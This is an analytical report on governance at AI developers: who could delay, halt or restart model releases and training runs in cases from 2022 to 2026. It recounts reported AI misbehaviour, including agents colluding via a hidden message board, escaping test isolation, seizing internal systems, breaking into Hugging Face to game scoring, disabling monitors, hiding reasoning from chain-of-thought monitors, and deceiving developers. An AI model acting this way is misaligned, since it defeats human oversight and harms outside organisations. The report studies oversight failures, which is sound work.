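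The third account comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (2026), Peters reported her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Hagey identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

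Altman might have misunderstood his lawyers, but Murati rejected that explanation. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). She knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but could only infer what Kwon had told Altman. She also now runs a competitor to OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab. Her account establishes that Altman said the review was unnecessary, but not that the review was skipped.

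Together, the three accounts are fairly convincing evidence that the joint board's formal right of review was weak in practice. Microsoft, one of the two companies that set up the board, seems to have bypassed it in India. The nonprofit's directors could have enforced the rule, but they often did not know what was going on. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Lopatto, 2026).

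OpenAI faced no consequences at the time for skipping a review. The directors eventually used their strongest power in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one action, had led to the decision. Altman returned within days, after staff protested. If a board's only effective response to a missed review is to dismiss the chief executive, it will seldom respond.

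### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first major test of its Preparedness Framework, under which the company's leadership made the launch decision. In July the *Washington Post* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet its launch date. It had also planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release, according to the report. One of the people said "we basically failed at the process".

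OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. These accounts largely agree on the facts but differ on whether a test counts as a safeguard if the launch date is already fixed.

In a system card (a long report on a model's tests and safeguards) published in August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for risk, which the framework allowed. So there is no sign that leadership overruled a finding. But reviewers learn less in a week than in a month, and because the launch date was fixed, OpenAI would probably have released the model even if the results had been inconclusive. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, although OpenAI's response confirms much of what they said about the pressure.

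### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos

Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The new measures made the model harder to steal and blocked a narrow range of dangerous requests.

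The policy in force assigned this judgment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), so Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan almost certainly made it. Kaplan explained the reasons to *Time* magazine. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether either of them needed persuading.

The protections caused little visible disruption. They came out on the same day as the model, and the main burden on customers was that the filters would sometimes block a harmless question. Eight days before the launch, a new version of the policy had narrowed the security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. The board has to approve such changes, so it affected what the protections had to achieve, while the two officers decided whether to apply them.

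Still, Anthropic chose caution when it was uncertain, though it could have argued that nobody had proved the model dangerous. This is what one would hope for from a policy that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to launch.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations that would use the model for defence. This was a much bigger sacrifice than the Opus 4 protections, since Anthropic gave up selling its best model to most of its customers. But the restriction also brought it publicity and close ties with large companies.

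It is harder to establish who decided to keep Mythos off the general market. According to the model's system card, the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it did not result from the RSO's right of joint approval. The chief executive could have ordered it alone, and Kaplan could have argued for it as a co-founder and head of research. Nothing public suggests that the board or the trust forced it. Anthropic's written safety rules therefore did not require its most expensive act of restraint up to then, which reflects well on the people in charge but is little evidence that the rules work.

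### GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said OpenAI had launched the model without safeguards against the model itself behaving dangerously, which the framework required in addition to safeguards against misuse.

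OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. Nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) endorsed the narrow reading before the launch or whether OpenAI came up with the argument afterwards. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain still cited the release as one reason to doubt OpenAI's compliance. OpenAI's newer framework for regulators might make it harder to bring a similar complaint.

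Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. Sixty British lawmakers later argued that the delay broke commitments Google had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google maintained that it had tested the model before release and had kept its commitments. It had said in the spring that documentation would follow once the model was generally available.

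The dates are easy to check and show that many people were using the model before they could read about its risks, as critics said. They don't show that anyone bypassed an internal review. Since Google doesn't disclose who sits on its Launch Review forum, outsiders can't tell whether a council asked for the documents first and lost the argument, or never raised the issue. The label "experimental" mattered because a company that can choose the label can also choose when its duty to publish begins, unless the rules define release by how many people can use the model.

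### Astra's four weeks

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a safety framework slowing the release of a flagship model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

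On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use the most powerful cyber capabilities.

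The case for releasing Astra rested on better safeguards and behaviour. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past the model's own refusals but still faced other filters. In a second evaluation, researchers gave each model extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

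OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged that the improvement in Astra's behaviour outweighed the loss of visibility. That may be right, but evidence of good behaviour is less reliable if a model can hide its reasons.

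Neither announcement names the person or body that approved the release. Under the written rules, Altman or his delegate would have decided after receiving the SAG's advice, and the SSC would have made the final decision if its contractual right of approval works as described. The committee may have examined Astra closely before approving it, or approved it with little scrutiny. Paul Christiano, the member most likely to have pressed the technical objections, joined six days after the launch.

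OpenAI lost nearly four weeks on its most important product, and it now uses extra computing power to monitor every use of Astra that involves tools. Fortune (2026) reported that the new security controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. Safety checks also sometimes interrupted customers' legitimate work. Even so, only two days separated the formal finding from the launch, which suggests that the decision to release was nearly settled by September 1.

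### The model that OpenAI cancelled

Later that month OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of how it reported its actions.

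The Associated Press described OpenAI's decision to hold back the model as a delay (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026), while CBS News reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI gave up on that version but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). By November, Mowshowitz was reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra.

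The news broke at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The company still had something to show at the conference. That day, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card for the existing GPT-6 Astra, covering "dots", always-on agents that run on that model.

Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had just found that the older model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI's own tests before the launch had been much more reassuring. The company kept selling Astra despite the institute's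 findings, although it had held back the new model because of its own results. It is much harder to decide to withdraw a product that customers already depend on than to postpone a new one.

Jain had no published right to block GPT-6.1, but she was the one who explained the decision. Her team's tests probably persuaded the company's leadership, which is how an adviser gains real authority. But Altman may have needed little persuading. OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents involving its agents and had paused training again that month, so launching a more deceptive model would have been commercially risky as well as dangerous. Jain's influence would be easier to judge if she had stopped a model when the company was not dealing with such problems.

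### Two models withdrawn by government order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to an October analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare*. Neither the RSO, the chief executive, the board nor the trust could lawfully have refused to withdraw them.

Two weeks after that order, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials were approving access customer by customer because of security concerns. OpenAI limited the release, although this was formally only a request. The Anthropic order had shown what could happen to a company that declined, so officials had real authority over GPT-5.6 without a formal licensing power.

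Jackson thinks governments should have this role openly. He gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 but calls it negligent to rely on any private company to make such decisions, because each has a financial incentive to keep the best model on the market and a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. His point about competition is the stronger one, because an honest safety officer can resist pressure from the sales department but has no power over what competitors release.

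The June actions only partly support his view. They show that a government can remove a model within a day and that the developer can survive the removal, but not that officials judge the danger better than the developer's own staff do.

### Delay and refusal

The table lists the cases by date. For the two SSC requests, the date is that of the testimony.

| Case | Who could have stopped the release | Who visibly decided | How long the model waited |
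|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Deployment Safety Board, in principle | Microsoft | No wait |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Chief executive | OpenAI's leadership | No wait |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unclear | Google, nobody named | No wait |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chief executive or RSO | Chief executive and RSO, under the policy | No visible wait |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Chief executive or SSC | OpenAI, nobody named | No visible wait |
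| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Chief executive, at least | Anthropic, nobody named | Selected organisations only |
| Two SSC requests, May 2026 | SSC | SSC, without pushback | Undisclosed |
| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | 19 days off the market |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Chief executive or SSC | OpenAI, nobody named | Nearly four weeks |
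| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Chief executive or SSC | OpenAI, with Jain giving the reasons | Never released in that version |

A company can accept a delay much more easily than a refusal. The committee can request a few more weeks without proving that the model is too dangerous to sell, and management can agree without admitting that it is. This probably explains why Kolter met no pushback. It also means that his record doesn't show what would happen if the committee objected to a model that more testing would not fix.

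A delay that lasts until a condition is met can have most of the effect of a refusal, but the committee's power then depends on who judges whether the condition has been met. The company has to satisfy the SSC if the committee makes that judgment. If management makes it, as may have happened with Astra, the delay allows time for better safeguards, but the committee has little control over how good they are.

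The distinction between delaying and cancelling a release also fades as releases speed up. When a new version arrives every month or two, an eight-week delay can leave a version with no commercial use, because its successor is ready. GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI's customers had a newer Astra by November. Faster releases also mean that a developer loses less by cancelling a single version than it would have in 2023, so outsiders should be a little less impressed when one does.

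Refusing to continue a whole line of models would be much more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and giving selected partners early access, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, a decision its chief executive announced himself. A safety officer's power to refuse will remain untested until an officer objects to a model that the chief executive wants to launch, with no quick fix available and no replacement ready.

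## Incidents during training and testing in 2026: who could stop the work

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the work that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In June, on-call staff advised that a suspicious test could continue. In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after discovering that its agents had taken over part of its own systems. OpenAI's account of these decisions names no executive and describes no role for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

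Both bodies were poorly placed to intervene because their clearest powers concern releases. A release has a set date and needs someone's approval, but a test can run for weeks without anyone having to approve it again. OpenAI never planned to sell the research prototype behind most of the attack, so the SAG would not have been asked for a recommendation on releasing it. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development did not apply because the company had not yet classified any model as Critical. Its framework does cover agents used only by staff, but whether that includes a prototype under test is debatable.

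The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and turns off some protections so that the results show the model's full ability. The models therefore had much lighter restrictions than usual before any committee had results to review.

### Eight weeks of warnings

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automated scoring. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and its public statements.

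| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found or did | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No decision on record |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Responders' names and ranks undisclosed |
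| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed after repairs | Undisclosed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge | None |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to connect the agents to the break-in, and OpenAI stopped ExploitGym | Undisclosed |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role and said it was regularly briefing the SSC | Undisclosed |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model | Undisclosed |

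OpenAI has not said which team noticed the problem in May or whom the team told. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

The June decision is easier to defend than it looks, but the responders already knew that the agents were not staying inside the test. They had worked out that agents were communicating and using the message board to move through the network. In the decision's defense, staff had asked the models to hack, so strange network activity could have looked like the test working as intended. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries Reuters reporting, also cites four people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced too much data for staff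 to watch every system in real time.

It is also unclear whether the on-call staff made the final decision. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that stopping was not required, but doesn't say whom they advised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that they determined this themselves. If nobody more senior considered the question, the on-call staff had real authority over one of OpenAI's riskiest experiments, whatever their formal rank.

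The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. Responders had removed exposed credentials, blocked the known routes to administrator access and rebuilt the service. Those repairs addressed how the agents had got in, but not whether they would try again. The people leading the response did not understand the significance of the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days before the outage investigation. Agents were back on the internet by July 8.

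A specialist in model behaviour might have asked why the agents were cooperating and refused to restart the tests until someone could answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone with that expertise took part in the decision. It seems that one group of responders didn't pass on to another what on-call staff had learned in June, and that this happened well below the level of any committee.

### What the public record leaves out

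Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They are therefore a strong source on what the agents did, but they did not investigate how OpenAI's managers responded. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the sighting in May. The company's own investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope.

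Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as July 7 to 13. That fits the transcripts, since nearly all of them dated from July 7 or later. On either description of the period, the investigators could not check the decisions made in May and had little evidence about the June 27 alert.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting but that they stood by their conclusions.

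The account of who decided what therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own statements. Some of these are credible because they embarrass the company. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a summary published the same day that they "should have". But a company can more easily admit that it missed a warning than that a particular executive ignored it, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders rule out that an executive did.

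Reuters' sources described other warning signs from before July, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself and tests in which monitoring systems were disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether these were linked to the attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. OpenAI later confirmed in its August report that agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, which supports Reuters' general account but not every detail.

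### When the Safety and Security Committee learned of it

In its first public announcement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the SSC was receiving regular briefings on the company's new controls on research infrastructure and their effects. An updated version said the company was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go over the matter with both the SSC and the SAG once the review was complete.

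These statements show that the committee had a role after the break-in, but not whether it directed the inquiry, questioned the people running it or only received updates. Executives seem to have become closely involved at about the same time. OpenAI writes that teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" after it had identified the scope of the problem, but it doesn't give the date when Altman or anyone else first heard of it.

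The record does not show what the SSC knew in May and June. It probably didn't know much, since even the leaders handling the July 5 outage had missed the importance of the message board. If so, more power would not have helped the committee without better information. If someone had told the directors in June and they let the tests continue, they showed poor judgment, and more briefings would not fix that. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as it discovered the incidents, and what the committee did in response.

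Regulators may not have been able to compel an earlier warning either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. So a research prototype could fall outside both the committee's release powers and the regulator's reporting rules, even when it does more damage than a model on sale.

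### The August slowdown

OpenAI first responded to the incident by pausing the use of its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest run on hold. In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI said "we" took these steps and credited neither the SAG nor the SSC. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki discussed the new monitoring with reporters, according to Fortune, so research leaders at least helped to present the measures.

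Part of the slowdown followed from the Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models, as Axios reported. But the pause in reinforcement learning was also a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI said its new approach had to go beyond the framework. Someone with considerable authority therefore chose to do more than the rules required. Altman very likely agreed to it, though this is inferred from how much the decision set back the company's research.

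The decision to end the slowdown is just as hard to trace. On August 26 OpenAI said that its largest run remained on hold while smaller experiments produced more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It restarted the run on August 28, according to *Not For Private Gain*. The evidence may have arrived in those two days, or leadership may have already chosen the date. This was the most expensive restart decision of the summer, and OpenAI was still promising clearer rules that week on who could approve a restart.

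Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI therefore gave up time to a close rival when it paused, which makes the decision a stronger sign of caution, whoever made it.

### The September pause

On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet, although the company had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The second decision may have been made by someone more senior than the first, but OpenAI did not name who made either.

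OpenAI did not say who stopped the run, but its reason for stopping is more informative. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run because the incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions that the case relied on. A safety case like this makes it much easier for an employee to argue for halting a run, because they can point to a false assumption instead of having to prove that the model is about to cause harm. Nobody seems to have had such a document to point to on June 27.

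According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. If so, the people authorized to stop the run may have lacked a reliable way to do it. OpenAI had run into a related problem in July. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but then found another version still in light use and shut it down on July 29.

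Outside pressure may have contributed to the wider pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again, and later said this pause ran from September 20 to October 1.

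OpenAI's employees were also pressing for caution. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, 394 people at the company signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The petition gave them no formal right to stop anything, but a company that depends on scarce researchers has good reason to listen to that many of them. The number of signatures doesn't show that the signatories caused either pause.

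OpenAI did attach Saachi Jain's name to its decision, during the same pause, to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes that decision to concerns among the company's researchers. Training decisions also affect outsiders, as they did Hugging Face, but customers don't notice when a training run stops, so the company faces fewer questions about who stopped it.

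### Who can halt a job now

Under OpenAI's August plan, the staff who receive alerts have the power to stop dangerous work. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. They may end the experiments concerned, and OpenAI expects them to pause anything they can't clear within half an hour. The company was also building tools for "responders" to stop tests across all its systems by type of model, job or task. By November it could halt jobs centrally.

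The new default would probably have helped on June 27. The responders that day had found a real cause for the alert, so it wasn't a false alarm. A tired employee might still have cleared it because hacking was the purpose of the test. Whether the default applied at all would have depended on how severe the system rated the alert.

OpenAI has calculated that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is useful, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it. The monitoring improves safety more if the people it pages are required to act on what they find.

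If responders must pause every job whose severe alert they can't clear within half an hour, false alarms will cause some unnecessary pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that responders receive 100 severe alerts, of which five are real, and clear 70 of the 95 false ones in time. They would then pause 30 jobs, 25 of them unnecessarily. Researchers who lose a day's work five times for every real danger will complain, and their managers may begin to ask responders for more evidence before a pause. To keep the rule working, somebody senior has to defend responders who stop a job that later proves harmless.

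OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown, which would give more influence to whoever sets the monitor's threshold. A committee that wanted real authority over training could do more by controlling that threshold than by reviewing individual alerts.

The power to restart tests matters at least as much as the power to stop them. OpenAI halted its tests in July, then resumed them before the people in charge understood what had happened. In August it promised to clarify who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a return to normal. The technical report lists these decisions but doesn't assign any of them to a named post. The vetoes that senior reviewers gained in September fill part of this gap, but they would be more useful in a similar incident if they clearly covered tests too.

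It makes sense to let many people stop a job but only a few restart it, because a mistaken restart can compromise an outside company's credentials, while a mistaken stop only wastes some computing time. The SAG could approve restarts after a serious incident, with the SSC receiving the evidence beforehand. Both bodies would then have a defined role in work that never leads to a release, and an on-call engineer could still stop a job in an emergency without waiting for a committee.

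### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. He, Balesni and the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, wrote their letter to the oversight bodies about a week after they were fired.

In the letter, the three respond to several accusations but do not set out the company's case. They deny leaking to The Information for an article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the article undermined their work. They believe their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. Korbak, they write, tried to follow OpenAI's policies on the investigation while the company was still developing them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and discussed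 this with board members and senior executives.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email account. In their letter, the three write that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to. They say she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also mention rumours about a board-level memo, and say nobody had put that accusation to them.

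The letter gives one side of a dispute, and it can't establish whether OpenAI dismissed these people fairly. A company may legitimately dismiss people for mishandling confidential material. But whichever side is right about the individuals, the letter describes a serious problem for outside investigations. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's staff for data and explanations. If the employee who dealt with them lost his job soon afterwards, and colleagues don't know which of his actions was the offence, the next person in that position will probably share less.

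The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to embed independent evaluators (which it partly did in November), and to avoid making its models even harder to monitor. The first request would be easy to meet and would help OpenAI, because clear rules make real leaks easier to identify.

It is doubtful that the oversight bodies can act on the letter. The SAG only advises. The SSC has rights over "safety and security" decisions, but it is unclear whether firing safety researchers counts as one. The SSC could at least ask management for its reasons and interview the remaining staff without managers present. It has good reason to do so, because the warnings of May and June came from employees and it is unclear whether they reached the committee.

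According to Balesni, he lost his job even though he had discussed his work with directors and believed that senior people at OpenAI backed it. A rule that management can't dismiss certain safety staff without the board's consent protects them much more than a right to talk to the board.

### Anthropic's testing incidents

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations' systems during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes. *Not For Private Gain* says those incidents happened because staff had accidentally left the models in an environment without proper isolation, and considers OpenAI's incident arguably more serious than Anthropic's or Meta's.

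Who should be able to stop the work depends partly on how isolation fails. A second employee with a checklist might catch a colleague's test that was set up without isolation. OpenAI's agents, however, broke out of an environment that the company believed was isolated, so an employee using a checklist would have approved it. Stopping the agents required someone to notice what they were doing and have the authority to intervene during the run.

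Anthropic's written rules don't clearly give its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of stopping work during an incident. The officer's listed duties don't specifically include stopping a test. An accident during testing may not breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which case the officer wouldn't necessarily hear about it through the procedure for reporting breaches. Jared Kaplan, who probably still holds the post, could presumably stop a test anyway as the company's chief science officer. A successor without a second senior job might have to ask someone else to stop one.
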